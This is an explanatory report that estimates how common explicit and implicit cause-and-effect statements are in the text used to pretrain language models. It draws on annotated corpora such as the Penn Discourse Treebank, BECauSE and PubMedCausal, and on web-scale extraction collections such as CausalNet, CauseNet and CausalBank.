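# How much explicit cause-and-effect reasoning is in the text that language models are trained on

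## What counts as cause-and-effect reasoning in text, and what it would have to explain

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. After developers train it on trillions of words of web pages, books, reference works and program code, it can answer questions about causes, such as why a cellar flooded, what will happen if the owner ignores the drain, or whether a better pump would have saved the boiler. Some of the reasoning behind such answers is explicit in the training text, but much of it is not, because writers skip what their readers can fill in. How much is explicit, and whether that amount could account for what the models can do, depends on the contents of the training text, which nobody has read in full.

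### Pretraining and what it rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large and varied body of text (the pretraining corpus). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science written for governments, calls the resulting model a base model. It groups the later stages as post-training, which refines the base model with further examples and with rewards for good answers.

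A model takes in text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, measured 4.84 bytes (just under five characters) per token on English web text. They pretrained their model, Trinity Large, on 17 trillion tokens.

A language model is trained to predict the next token at every position in a text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models determine causal structure in text, gives the example of an answer about machine learning and epistemology that has reached "process of knowledge". The model continues with "acquisition, justification, and understanding", one token at a time, with each comma as a separate token. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability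 it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

That penalty isn't defined in terms of causes, but tracking them can help a model predict the next word. For example, given the text "The drain was blocked, it rained all night, and by morning the cellar was", a model that uses only which words tend to follow "was" will spread its probability over many words. A model that also tracks the drain and the rain can put most of its probability on "flooded", and can lower that probability if the text says the drain was clear. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued more generally in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it.

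The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model can also lower the penalty by learning associations. Texts about flooded cellars mention pumps, so a model can learn to expect "pump" near "flooded cellar" without learning whether the pump brings the water or removes it. Prediction does provably reward getting long stretches right. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) studied recurrent neural networks, an older type of network, optimized for next-token prediction. They proved that no algorithm of bounded length that examines the next k tokens can tell the model's continuation of a document from the real one, and that the model size needed grows only polynomially with k. So if a short program could catch a model's causal errors by reading k tokens, a model that meets the theorem's conditions cannot make many more of them than human writers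 do. The theorem shows that the model's output resembles real text, including its human errors, but not how the network achieves this.

### Four grades of explicitness

"Causal reasoning in text" covers passages that differ a great deal in how much they would teach. Here is an invented note from a homeowner, with four grades marked:

> (a) Saturday's storm flooded the cellar. (b) The drain in the window well was blocked, so the well filled with rain, and the weight of the water cracked the pane. (c) If we replace the glass and leave the drain alone, the next big storm will break the new pane too. (d) At first I blamed a burst pipe. But the water meter stood still with every tap shut, so no pipe was leaking. Then I suspected groundwater, but the neighbours' cellar is deeper than ours and it stayed dry. The mud was thickest under the window, and when I dug there I found the drain full of leaves.

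Passage (a) is a causal claim, a statement that one thing causes, prevents or affects another, whether or not the statement is true. Passage (b) is a causal chain, which links three or more events or conditions by stated causes, in this case the blocked drain, the full well and the cracked pane. Passage (c) is consequence reasoning, which works out what would follow from an action, a change or a supposition. Passage (d) is a reasoning trace, a written record of someone working on a problem, with intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts.

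The homeowner's letter to the insurer would probably contain (a) and (b). It would leave out the burst pipe and the groundwater, since the insurer has no use for ideas that turned out wrong. On one view, most published text is like that letter in that it gives a compressed result and omits the thinking that produced it. If so, a corpus could contain many causal claims but few demonstrations of how people arrive at them.

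### Explicit and implicit links

A causal link is explicit if words such as "because", "so" or "leads to" mark it, and implicit if the reader has to supply it. For example, the link is implicit in "The boiler stood in water all night. We had no heating for a week." A rough test for an implicit link is to put "so" between the sentences and see whether the meaning stays the same. *ClimateCause* (2026), a set of annotated statements from climate reports, includes a subtler case, a sentence that gives one range of sea-level rise for 1.5°C of warming and a higher range for 2°C. No word in it marks warming as the cause of the rise, but readers have to infer that link to understand the sentence.

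What counts as causal depends on the annotation rules, so any count of causal statements does too. *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016) attributes the difficulty to causality itself, which exists independently of the words that express it and has no agreed definition among researchers in language processing. Annotation rules differ, for example, on verbs whose meaning includes an effect. *Data Processing and Annotation Schemes for FinCausal Shared Task* (2020), written for a competition on financial text, excludes sentences like "The company raised its provisions", although "raised" means "caused to rise". That rule would also exclude the storm that "flooded" the cellar in passage (a). *PubMedCausal* (2026), a scheme for biomedical text, counts "X reduced Y" as causal.

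Reported claims raise a different problem. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) tells its annotators that "He claimed loud volumes cause deafness" is not causal, because a claim of causality is not causality. That rule is sensible for collecting facts about hearing, but wrong for asking what a language model could have learned, because the words "loud volumes cause deafness" are in the training text either way.

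Counting cause-and-effect pairs loses the most information when the reasoning forms a chain. In *PubMedCausal*, annotators record "A causes B, and B causes C" as two pairs and may not add "A causes C" unless the text supports it. This rule keeps the annotations faithful to the passage, but a list of pairs doesn't show whether one writer connected the two claims or whether they came from different articles.

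### From claims to causal models

A pile of causal claims may contradict itself or run in circles, as Hagen, Allein and Potthast (2026) note in *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality*, whereas a causal model commits itself to one account of how a system works. The standard formal version is the structural causal model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

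- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model explains;
- for each explained variable, a function vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ) that computes its value from its direct causes, or "parents", paᵢ and its background factors uᵢ;
- a probability distribution over U.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value and leaving all the other functions unchanged.

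Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes three levels of questions that such a model can answer. Association, P(y | x), concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Past sales data alone cannot settle that, because customers may behave differently under the new price. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. A controlled experiment alone does not answer this, since nobody can rerun the same headache without the aspirin.

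A simple example shows how data from one level can fail to answer a question at the next. Suppose a cellar has a water alarm, and the records show flood and alarm together on half of all nights and neither on the rest. In one model, a coin toss decides whether there is a flood, and the flood sets off the alarm. In another, the coin toss decides whether the alarm sounds, and the alarm causes the flood. Both models produce exactly these records. But if someone sets off the alarm with its test button, the chance of a flood stays at one half in the first model and rises to one in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels.

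The theorem still allows a language model to acquire causal knowledge, because the text it learns from, though observational data, contains reports of interventions. "I pressed the test button and the floor stayed dry" is a string of tokens to the model, but it reports the result of an experiment. Writers also argue about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The theorem does mean that the causal information has to come from what the text says or from assumptions that the learner brings to it.

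### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the recall explanation, a model answers causal questions by repeating answers stated in its training text. Asked why cellars flood, it repeats what thousands of pages say about blocked drains. Critics call a system that does only this a "causal parrot", and Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built the test problems in *CausalDS* from scratch partly to rule it out. If models rely only on recall, their accuracy on a causal question should follow how often the corpus states the answer. It should be poor for links that few people write about and fall sharply on new cases, such as a machine with invented parts.

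According to the procedure explanation, models learn to reason from text that shows how to do something, such as tutorials, worked solutions, troubleshooting guides and code. A model can then answer a question that was not in its training data, provided the method appeared there often enough. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) argued for this explanation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, after tracing answers to simple mathematical problems back to training documents. The explanation predicts that many documents showing the same method each have a small influence on an answer, and that the same documents influence answers to many questions of one type. It also predicts that models can solve new problems the method fits, but fail when nobody has written down the method they need.

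The inference explanation is the most ambitious. It holds that a model uses the way events occur together across many descriptions to infer causal structure that the text does not state. If that is right, a model should be competent at causal reasoning even where causal wording is scarce. Removing "because" sentences from the corpus should do limited damage, and the network might contain something that corresponds to the inferred structure.

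These accounts are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a model has read in one place that blocked drains fill window wells and in another that water pressure cracks glass, and it then explains a broken pane by connecting the two. It recalled both links, but it needed either a learned method or an inference to join them. Problems with meaningless variable names rule out recall of the answer but not use of a learned method, since textbooks describe how to hold other factors fixed while testing one. The same model may well recall the causes of scurvy and reason about a cellar it has never read about.

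### What the models can do, and what else they learned from

Language models now show considerable skill at causal reasoning, and that skill needs explaining. Leban and colleagues gave twelve current models invented stories with data from a hidden causal model. All twelve made almost no errors in recovering the causal graph that the stories implied, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the pass-or-fail tasks on the more realistic of two exams. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the variable names with random strings. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of direct causes in all fifteen problems of a fixed set, though weaker models often failed to design the experiments they needed.

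Human text does not have to explain all of that. During post-training, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers to maths or coding problems, so it can practise reasoning well beyond what it has read. Several frontier coding models also go through "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts this stage at hundreds of billions of tokens and describes a recipe of mostly natural software-engineering data, with a limited share of records of AI agents at work.

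Pretraining text is no longer all written by humans either. For Trinity Large, DatologyAI prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text in the process, mostly by rephrasing web documents. Some of the rephrasing turned pages into questions and answers or made their tone more instructive, which could easily make explicit a causal link that the original author left implicit. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further with SYNTH, an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus expanded from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The models that write such text were themselves trained on human text, so part of the question becomes how much explicit causal reasoning that human text contained. Still, a base model with a known corpus is much better evidence about human text than a finished commercial model is.

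### Shares by sentence, document and token

Prevalence is the share of text units that have a given feature, and the choice of unit can change the answer severalfold. A hypothetical corpus contains 100 documents. Ninety are web pages of ten sentences each, and half of those pages contain one causal sentence. The other ten are repair manuals of 1,000 sentences each, and 100 sentences in each manual are causal. Each causal sentence is 30 tokens long, and every other sentence is 20.

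| Unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Documents with at least one causal sentence | 55% |
| Sentences that are causal | 9.6% |
| Tokens inside causal sentences | 13.7% |
| Tokens inside documents with at least one causal sentence | 96% |

All four figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline. The share of documents with at least one causal sentence is especially easy to misread because it rises with document length. If each sentence independently has a one-in-ten chance of being causal, a ten-sentence page has a 65% chance of containing at least one, and a hundred-sentence page is nearly certain to. Real corpora contain both very short and very long documents. Sirovatka and colleagues changed how they fed documents to Trinity Large partway through training because long documents could skew the balance of subjects within a batch.

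The token is the natural unit for a question about pretraining, because the training loss is computed for each token. Even then, a percentage can mislead because the corpora are so large. If 0.01% of the tokens in Trinity Large's training text were inside reasoning traces, that would still be 1.7 billion tokens, or more than ten thousand long books of people working through problems.

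## Counting causal links in hand-annotated samples

The most direct way to measure causal language is to have people mark every causal link in a text. Linguists have done this for decades, to study how writers connect sentences and to train software that finds the links automatically. They annotated newspapers, Reddit posts and medical articles rather than samples of a pretraining corpus, but pretraining corpora contain all these kinds of text.

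### How annotators find a link

Take the sentence "The pipes burst after the temperature fell to −10°C." It gives an order of events, and most readers will also see a cause. For doubtful cases like this, Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0*, gave their annotators five tests:

- A reader should be able to answer the question "Why did the pipes burst?"
- The cause should come before the effect.
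- The effect should not have been just as likely without the cause.
- It should be harder to claim the reverse, that the burst pipes lowered the temperature.
- A paraphrase with "because" or "causes" should work, such as "It is because the temperature fell that the pipes burst."

The sentence passes all five. "The pipes burst after we got back from Spain" passes only the test of time order.

The annotator then marks the cause, the effect and the connective, which is the word or phrase that signals the link (here "after"). Dunietz and colleagues covered only links with a connective, and left out verbs whose meaning includes the result, such as "kill", and vague phrases such as "linked to". They did not judge whether a claim was true.

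Implicit links need another method. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, is the main English resource that covers them. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, describes how annotators infer the relation between neighbouring sentences in a paragraph and write in a connective that would fit. In the earlier example of the flooded boiler and the week without heating, an annotator might write "so" between the sentences and label the second one a result. If another phrase, such as "this caused", already expresses the relation, the annotator marks that phrase instead. In the biomedical corpus BioCause, annotators put an empty marker between cause and effect, according to NaCTeM, Britain's National Centre for Text Mining.

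### How far annotators agree

Two annotators can agree often without agreeing about much. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In *PubMedCausal*, the biomedical scheme from the previous section, annotators judged whether passages of two to five sentences contained a causal link, and they agreed on 90% of them. Kappa was only 0.48 because most passages contain no causal link, and two people who usually answer "no" will usually agree by chance.

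Suppose each annotator marks 11% of the passages as causal. By chance they would agree on 0.11² + 0.89², or about 80%, and with actual agreement of 90% kappa comes to about 0.5. In that case both annotators mark the same 6% of passages, while at least one of them marks 16%. An estimate of prevalence could come out at either figure, depending on how the team settles disagreements. (For *PubMedCausal*, a panel reviewed every disputed case.)

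Dunietz and colleagues tested agreement between two annotators on 260 sentences and reported an F1 score of 0.77 for connectives. F1 here is twice the number of connectives that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of their two totals. If each had marked 100, they would have had 77 in common. When they marked the same connective, they chose exactly the same words for the cause 89% of the time and for the effect 86% of the time. The hard part is therefore deciding whether there is a causal link at all, and any count depends on that decision.

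Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) note in *GDTB*, a newer corpus in the same style, that the Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 has no comprehensive agreement figures. They cite 84% exact agreement on the labels of an earlier release, and 60% for a project in which crowd workers labelled implicit links. Webber and colleagues point out that agreement on single items doesn't guarantee consistent treatment across a large corpus, so they also listed every pairing of connective and label and reviewed the unusual ones. They still missed some links, and a later repair added 45 implicit relations, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* page.

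### Causes, conditions and purposes in the *Wall Street Journal*

The treebank contains 53,631 relations of all kinds, including contrast, time order and elaboration. The manual's appendices list how many carry each label, and adding up the relevant entries gives these totals:

| Label | Explicit connective | Implicit | Other wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 2,358 (26%) | 5,785 (64%) | 939 (10%) | 9,082 |
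| Condition | 1,491 (85%) | 199 (11%) | 74 (4%) | 1,764 |
| Purpose | 382 (21%) | 1,373 (77%) | 35 (2%) | 1,790 |

"Other wording" means phrases like "this caused" and constructions like "so loud that". A relation can have two labels, so the totals count labels rather than relations.

There are 9,082 cause labels, equal to about 17% of the number of relations, and nearly two thirds of these labels are implicit. A search for the word "because" would have found 833 of them, or 9%. Among explicit connectives, "as", "so" and "when" together mark almost as many causes as "because" does. Human readers can find thousands of links that no list of causal words would catch.

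The 64% overstates how much writers leave unsaid, though, because the treebank covers links between clauses but omits most links within a clause. It would not count "The storm caused the flood" or "The cellar flooded because of the storm", even though both links are explicit. The implicit share for purposes is even more misleading. In 1,267 cases, annotators supplied the connective "in order", mostly before a clause that already began with "to", as in "She dug to find the drain", which leaves the reader almost nothing to infer.

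Conditions and purposes are the annotated relations closest to reasoning about consequences. A condition links a situation that has not come about to what would follow if it did. A purpose links an action to the result someone hopes to get from it. Conditions are mostly explicit, presumably because it is hard to express one without "if" or a similar word. Not every "if" is causal ("If he comes, he'll bring his wife"), but Dunietz and colleagues found that 84% of the conditionals they annotated were. Each label covers only a single step, so a paragraph that works through five consequences of a rate cut would appear in the table as a few separate labels, and the totals do not show how often such paragraphs occur.

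The treebank also contains causal information outside the relations labelled as causes. Annotators use the label "concession" when one clause creates a causal expectation and the other denies it, as in "The drain was clear, but the cellar flooded." That sentence implies that a clear drain normally keeps the cellar dry. The word "but" alone introduces 3,063 such denials, more than all the explicit connectives labelled as causes combined.

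### Links per 1,000 words

Liu and colleagues give the treebank's size as 1,156,308 tokens. These are linguists' tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, rather than the word pieces that a language model reads. The rate for causes is:

9,082 ÷ 1,156,308 × 1,000 ≈ 7.9 per 1,000 tokens

If one token in eight is a punctuation mark, there are about 9 causal links per 1,000 words, of which 3.3 are marked in some way and 5.7 are implicit. Conditions add roughly 1.7 per 1,000 words, and purposes roughly 1.8.

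Dunietz and colleagues found 1,803 causal links in 5,380 sentences. At 20 to 25 words a sentence, their corpus is between 107,600 and 134,500 words long:

1,803 ÷ 134,500 × 1,000 ≈ 13 per 1,000 words

1,803 ÷ 107,600 × 1,000 ≈ 17 per 1,000 words

All of these links are explicit. Because they include purposes and causal conditions, the fair comparison is with every marked cause, condition and purpose in the treebank, a total of 5,279 labels or about 5 per 1,000 words. The BECauSE rate is around three times as high, even though most of the corpus is also newspaper prose and 47 of its documents come from the same *Wall Street Journal* collection. Dunietz and colleagues added congressional hearings and dropped earnings reports, which may explain some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from their definition, which also covers causal verbs such as "prevent", as well as causal nouns, adjectives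 and prepositions.

Adding the treebank's implicit causes to the BECauSE rate gives around 20 causal links per 1,000 words of newspaper prose. This figure is rough because the two schemes may overlap. But even if web text had only a tenth as many, ten trillion words of it would contain 20 billion causal links. Models therefore have plenty of causal claims to recall, as the recall explanation requires, though not necessarily ones relevant to a given question. In BECauSE, 45% of the links concern people's motives or purposes, such as why a senator changed her vote, and these would be of little help in answering a question about a flooded cellar.

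### Speech, how-to guides and other genres

Newspapers may be a poor guide to other kinds of text. In the classic comparison of causal linking in spoken and written English, Bengt Altenberg (1984) sorted the links into adverbs ("therefore"), prepositions ("because of"), subordinating conjunctions ("because") and links built into a clause ("the reason was"). A scheme that counts only conjunctions and adverbs would miss the other two categories, and the error would differ between genres if their writers or speakers favour different forms.

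*GDTB* covers 16 genres, from court transcripts to video blogs. Liu and colleagues converted existing annotations into the style of the older *Wall Street Journal* treebank, partly by software and partly by hand. Their genre totals count all relations between clauses, not just causal ones. News has the fewest, at 45 per 1,000 tokens. Academic writing has 47, Reddit 70, how-to guides 78 and video blogs 84. The *Wall Street Journal* treebank has 46, close to the *GDTB* figure for news.

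If causes made up the same 17% in every genre, how-to guides would have about 13 cause labels per 1,000 tokens, against fewer than 8 for news. The share may well be lower in how-to guides, because many of their links only mark which step comes next. Still, the figures suggest that news has relatively few connected clauses of any kind, and the procedure explanation relies on how-to guides, not news.

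### Why the explicit-to-implicit ratio varies so much

The share of causal links that are implicit varies even more than the overall rate, as three biomedical corpora show. *BioCause* reports 801 explicit and 50 implicit links in its articles (6% implicit). For comparison, it lists 467 explicit and 98 implicit links in an older collection, the Biomedical Discourse Relation Bank (17%). *PubMedCausal* reports 4,096 explicit and 2,395 implicit links (37%).

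Biomedical authors are unlikely to write so differently from one collection to the next. *PubMedCausal* has a short list of causal markers, including "due to" and "leads to", and a link without one of them can be labelled implicit. In one published example labelled implicit, victimization "significantly increased the likelihood" of psychosis. Another joins two sentences with "Consequently". Most readers would call both explicit.

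Layout also affects the counts. Across its 16 genres, *GDTB* has 1.6 explicit relations for every implicit one, compared with 1.1 in the *Wall Street Journal*. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower implicit share to shorter paragraphs, because annotators look for implicit relations only between sentences of the same paragraph. Under this rule, a web page made up of one-sentence paragraphs would have few implicit relations, even if its readers had to infer many. Liu and colleagues' conversion probably also missed some implicit relations.

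### Reddit posts about the pandemic

*A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 Reddit posts about COVID-19 and public health from 2020 to 2024. Five annotators independently decided whether each post contained causal language. For the causal posts, they then decided whether the link was explicit or implicit, marked the words for cause and effect, and wrote a short summary of the claim. A sixth person led the discussion of disagreements. The annotators labelled 600 posts (45%) causal, 357 with explicit links and 243 with implicit ones.

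For another 8,800 posts, OpenAI's model GPT-4o proposed the labels and the experts reviewed them. Of these posts, 3,054 (35%) were causal, split almost evenly between explicit and implicit. Both sets were randomly selected and balanced across the same 43 forums, and the gap of more than ten points between their causal shares is far too large to be chance with samples of this size. The most likely reason is the change in labelling method. The reviewers judged 90% of GPT-4o's causal-or-not labels correct, but only 70% of its explicit-or-implicit labels. They agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.89 and 0.78), but checking existing labels is easier than labelling a post from scratch.

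These percentages cannot be turned into a rate per 1,000 words, because a post with five causal links counts once. They are also weak evidence about Reddit as a whole, because people who discuss a pandemic spend much of their time on what spreads a disease and what stops it. A forum about watches or football would probably have a lower share.

### What a search for "causality" does to a count

*PubMedCausal* shows the effect of selection more plainly and explains why its sample is biased. Usable causal links are fairly sparse in biomedical abstracts, so a random sample would have needed a much larger budget. The team instead searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, for the word "causality" and retrieved 24,603 abstracts. They split these into short passages, annotated 30,000 of them, and found causal links in 3,945 (13%).

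The 13% figure is not necessarily a ceiling. A search for causality may turn up more causal language than usual, but it also favours papers about methods and risk factors, in which authors often discuss whether a link exists without asserting one. It can miss an ordinary abstract in which a drug "reduces" blood pressure. The team also removed every passage that contained a number, and with them many clinical trial results. Annotators then excluded hedged claims such as "hypertension may increase stroke risk". Some of these choices raise the figure and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much.

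We can learn little about the whole database from the figure, because the overall rate depends almost entirely on the abstracts that nobody annotated. Suppose 2% of abstracts match the search and 13% of their passages are causal. The overall rate is then 5.2% if the rate in all other abstracts is 5%, and 19.9% if it is 20%.

The same problem limits how well the newspaper counts apply to a web crawl. The *Wall Street Journal* treebank isn't a random sample of the web, and its articles are so old that the word "website" does not occur in them. This matters more than the treebank's size. Trinity Large's training text is nearly 15 million times as long, but a random sample of the treebank's size would be enough to estimate the rate of something as common as a causal link to within a few percent.

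Rare kinds of text are hard to study in hand-annotated samples because the samples are small. If reasoning traces made up 0.01% of a corpus, a sample as large as the treebank would contain about 116 tokens of them on average, roughly one short paragraph.

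## Extracting causal claims from the web by machine

Software can process far more text than annotators can, and several teams have used it to collect causal claims from hundreds of millions of web pages or more. Most of them did this to answer questions or train other software, not to measure how common causal language is, so converting their totals into rates takes some work.

### Fixed patterns

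The simpler method is to search for fixed phrase patterns. In *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts*, Luo, Sha and colleagues listed 53 of them, including "A leads to B", "B due to A" and "if A, then B". When their program finds one, it takes up to ten words on each side. The pattern determines which side is the cause, since the cause comes before "leads to" but after "due to". The program then drops words like "the" and "of", reduces the others to their dictionary forms, and pairs every word on the cause side with every word on the effect side.

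For example, "The storm caused a tremendous amount of damage on the landing beaches" yields five pairs, linking "storm" to "tremendous", "amount", "damage", "landing" and "beach". Only the link to "damage" is a causal claim a reader would recognize. Luo and colleagues accepted this noise because they expected true pairs to stand out in a large enough collection.

*CauseNet* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2020) used software to find the patterns. The program started with eight familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both halves of a pair. From each sentence it recorded the grammatical path between the two nouns, for instance from the subject of "cause" to its object. It used these paths to find new pairs, then ran a second round starting from the best supported ones. This produced 53 patterns, coincidentally the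 same number as Luo's. A separate program identified where a phrase like "lack of exercise" begins and ends.

A grammatical path can match "Smoking, most doctors agree, causes cancer", even though other words separate the subject from the verb. But two of the ten most productive patterns use the phrase "associated with", so CauseNet also records many statements whose writers may have meant only a correlation.

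### Trained classifiers

The other method uses models trained on hand-labelled examples. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three steps. The sentence "Leaves had blocked the drain, and Saturday's rain flooded the cellar" can serve as an example.

1. A detector decides whether the sentence contains any causal information.
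2. A second model marks the phrases that could be causes or effects. Here they are "leaves had blocked the drain", "Saturday's rain" and "flooded the cellar".
3. A third model takes each ordered pair of phrases and decides whether the sentence presents one as the cause of the other. Three phrases make six ordered pairs, and two of them are causal, because the blocked drain and the rain both led to the flood.

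The sentence contains none of the usual causal phrases, so most pattern searches would miss it. A classifier can learn to recognize such cases, but it also learns its annotators' labelling rules, so if they didn't count verbs like "flooded" as causal, the classifier probably won't either.

### Three large collections

Luo and colleagues called their collection CausalNet. In *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2021) applied the same word-pairing method to text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and called the result the Cause Effect Graph.

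| Collection | Source text | What one entry is | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalNet | About 1.6 billion web pages from Bing | A pair of single words | 62.7 million |
| Cause Effect Graph | 5.14 terabytes of English text from Common Crawl | A pair of single words seen more than five times | 89.1 million |
| CauseNet | 733 million English web pages from 2012, plus Wikipedia | A pair of noun phrases | 11.6 million |

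The first two totals are not directly comparable because CausalNet's includes pairs seen five times or fewer and the other does not. Without those pairs, CausalNet's total falls to 13.3 million.

None of these totals measures how common causal claims are, because each counts distinct relations rather than statements. A million pages that say smoking causes cancer add one entry to CauseNet, while a single sentence about a storm can add up to five entries to CausalNet. The totals also depend on how much text the software processed, so a bigger crawl would have produced a bigger graph even if causal claims were no more common in it. When Heindorf and colleagues ran the same patterns over the web pages and Wikipedia, only 9% of the relations from Wikipedia's text also turned up on the web pages.

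The graphs also don't show how often people write out causal chains. Heindorf and colleagues joined relations end to end to form chains that no single source had stated. Some were sensible, such as lack of exercise leading to obesity, then diabetes, then blindness. Others were less sensible, such as lightning leading to fire, then damage, then cancer.

### From totals to rates

In CausalNet, each pair occurred 10.5 times on average, for a total of about 660 million occurrences on 1.6 billion pages. If a typical sentence yields five pairs, as the storm sentence does, the program found roughly one usable sentence for every twelve pages. That is very few, given that the wordings it searched for include "because" and "if". Either the pages contained little continuous prose or the program missed most of what it was meant to find.

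Li and colleagues provide a better numerator. Alongside their graph they built CausalBank, a collection of 314 million sentences, each split into a cause and an effect at a phrase such as "because" or "resulted in". They checked 1,000 of these sentences by hand and found that 95% expressed a meaningful causal relation. The denominator comes from Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, who prepared the text. After they had removed duplicate lines and split the rest into sentences, the English part had 59.13 billion lines and 975.63 billion tokens (again words and punctuation marks). That gives:

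314 million ÷ 59.13 billion ≈ 0.5% of lines

314 million ÷ 975.63 billion × 1,000 ≈ 0.3 per 1,000 tokens

In the *Wall Street Journal* treebank, "because" alone marks 0.7 causes per 1,000 tokens, more than twice CausalBank's rate for all its patterns combined. Some of the gap must come from the web text, which is full of captions and fragments, but much of it probably comes from the filters. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, negated statements and passive verbs, and they required at least two words on each side, which excludes "Smoking causes cancer". CausalBank's rate of 0.3 per 1,000 is therefore a minimum for explicit causal statements in web text. At that rate, a corpus of ten trillion words would contain 3 billion of them.

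The rate also depends on whether duplicate lines are counted. Removing them cut the English text by about 80%. One of the removed lines, "Add to", had occurred more than 1.3 billion times. The rate would be only about a fifth as high if it were measured against the raw crawl.

For CauseNet, Heindorf and colleagues found at least one causal relation on 1.7% of the web pages they searched and in 8.2% of Wikipedia articles. These figures count only pages that match one of 53 patterns, and they greatly underestimate how many pages contain a causal claim. At the rate in the hand-annotated BECauSE corpus, a 500-word page would have at least six explicit causal links.

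Heindorf and colleagues tested the graph's coverage using 1,829 real search queries of the form "can A cause B" to which the answer was yes. The graph contained 487 of these relations, or 27%. Some of the missing relations may not be in the crawl, and others may be there in different words. The program only had to extract each relation once, however many pages stated it, so it may have extracted far fewer than 27% of the individual statements. Some causes are so obvious that writers never state them. Heindorf and colleagues note that Wikipedia's article on free fall does not say that gravity causes objects to fall.

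### Titles from a science forum

Hagen, Allein and Potthast used trained classifiers on text that people write in order to report findings. They took the titles of posts on r/science, a Reddit forum whose rules require each post to link to peer-reviewed research or a professional summary of it. After removing duplicates and deleted posts, they had 807,335 titles from 2006 to 2022, with an average length of 13.2 words. From these their software extracted 198,641 relations, or about one for every four titles:

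807,335 × 13.2 ≈ 10.7 million words

198,641 ÷ 10.7 million × 1,000 ≈ 19 per 1,000 words

This is close to the rough figure of 20 per 1,000 words for newspaper prose, which is surprising for text that is almost entirely research findings. One reason is that many findings, such as a new species or the distance to a galaxy, aren't causal. The newspaper figure also includes people's motives and purposes, which are rare in science headlines.

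The number of causal relations extracted depends heavily on the subject. Nearly half of the titles about medicine yielded at least one. Physics and astronomy ranked third by number of posts but only eighth by number of relations. Psychology and environmental science had fewer posts, but each contributed about twice as many relations as physics and astronomy. So a pretraining corpus with a lot of medical text will probably contain more causal claims than an equally large one with a lot of astronomy.

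The software also misses some causal sentences and flags some that aren't causal. On test sentences labelled by people, the detector's recall (the share of causal sentences it flagged) was 83.6% on one set, 87.0% on another, and 91.7% on sentences from BECauSE 2.0, though that last set included only twelve causal sentences. All three sets are mostly news, so recall on Reddit titles could differ. Hagen, Allein and Potthast set the detector to flag doubtful titles because later steps can reject a false alarm but can't recover a title the detector dropped.

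Some false positives remain after all the steps. For example, the software recorded "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement" as a claim that the earthquake caused the movement. The title only means that scientists can infer the movement from the earthquake.

### Denials of causation

Of the relations from r/science, 8,564 (4.3%) are countercausal claims, which deny that one thing causes another. The share ranges from 2.2% in biochemistry and genetics to 8.4% in economics.

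Denials take many forms besides "A does not cause B". Hagen, Deckers and colleagues list "B happened despite A", "A was done in vain to achieve B" and "There is no evidence that A causes B", among others. A denial can also be in a different sentence from the claim it rejects, or consist of a single word, as in "He falsely said that A causes B".

Earlier datasets either left out statements that deny a causal link or labelled them as ordinary causal claims. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues rewrote causal sentences from a news corpus as denials and had annotators label them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.74). They showed that models trained without denials tend to label them as causal. Such a model can extract "sugar causes hyperactivity" from "sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity", which reverses the claim and inflates the count of causal statements.

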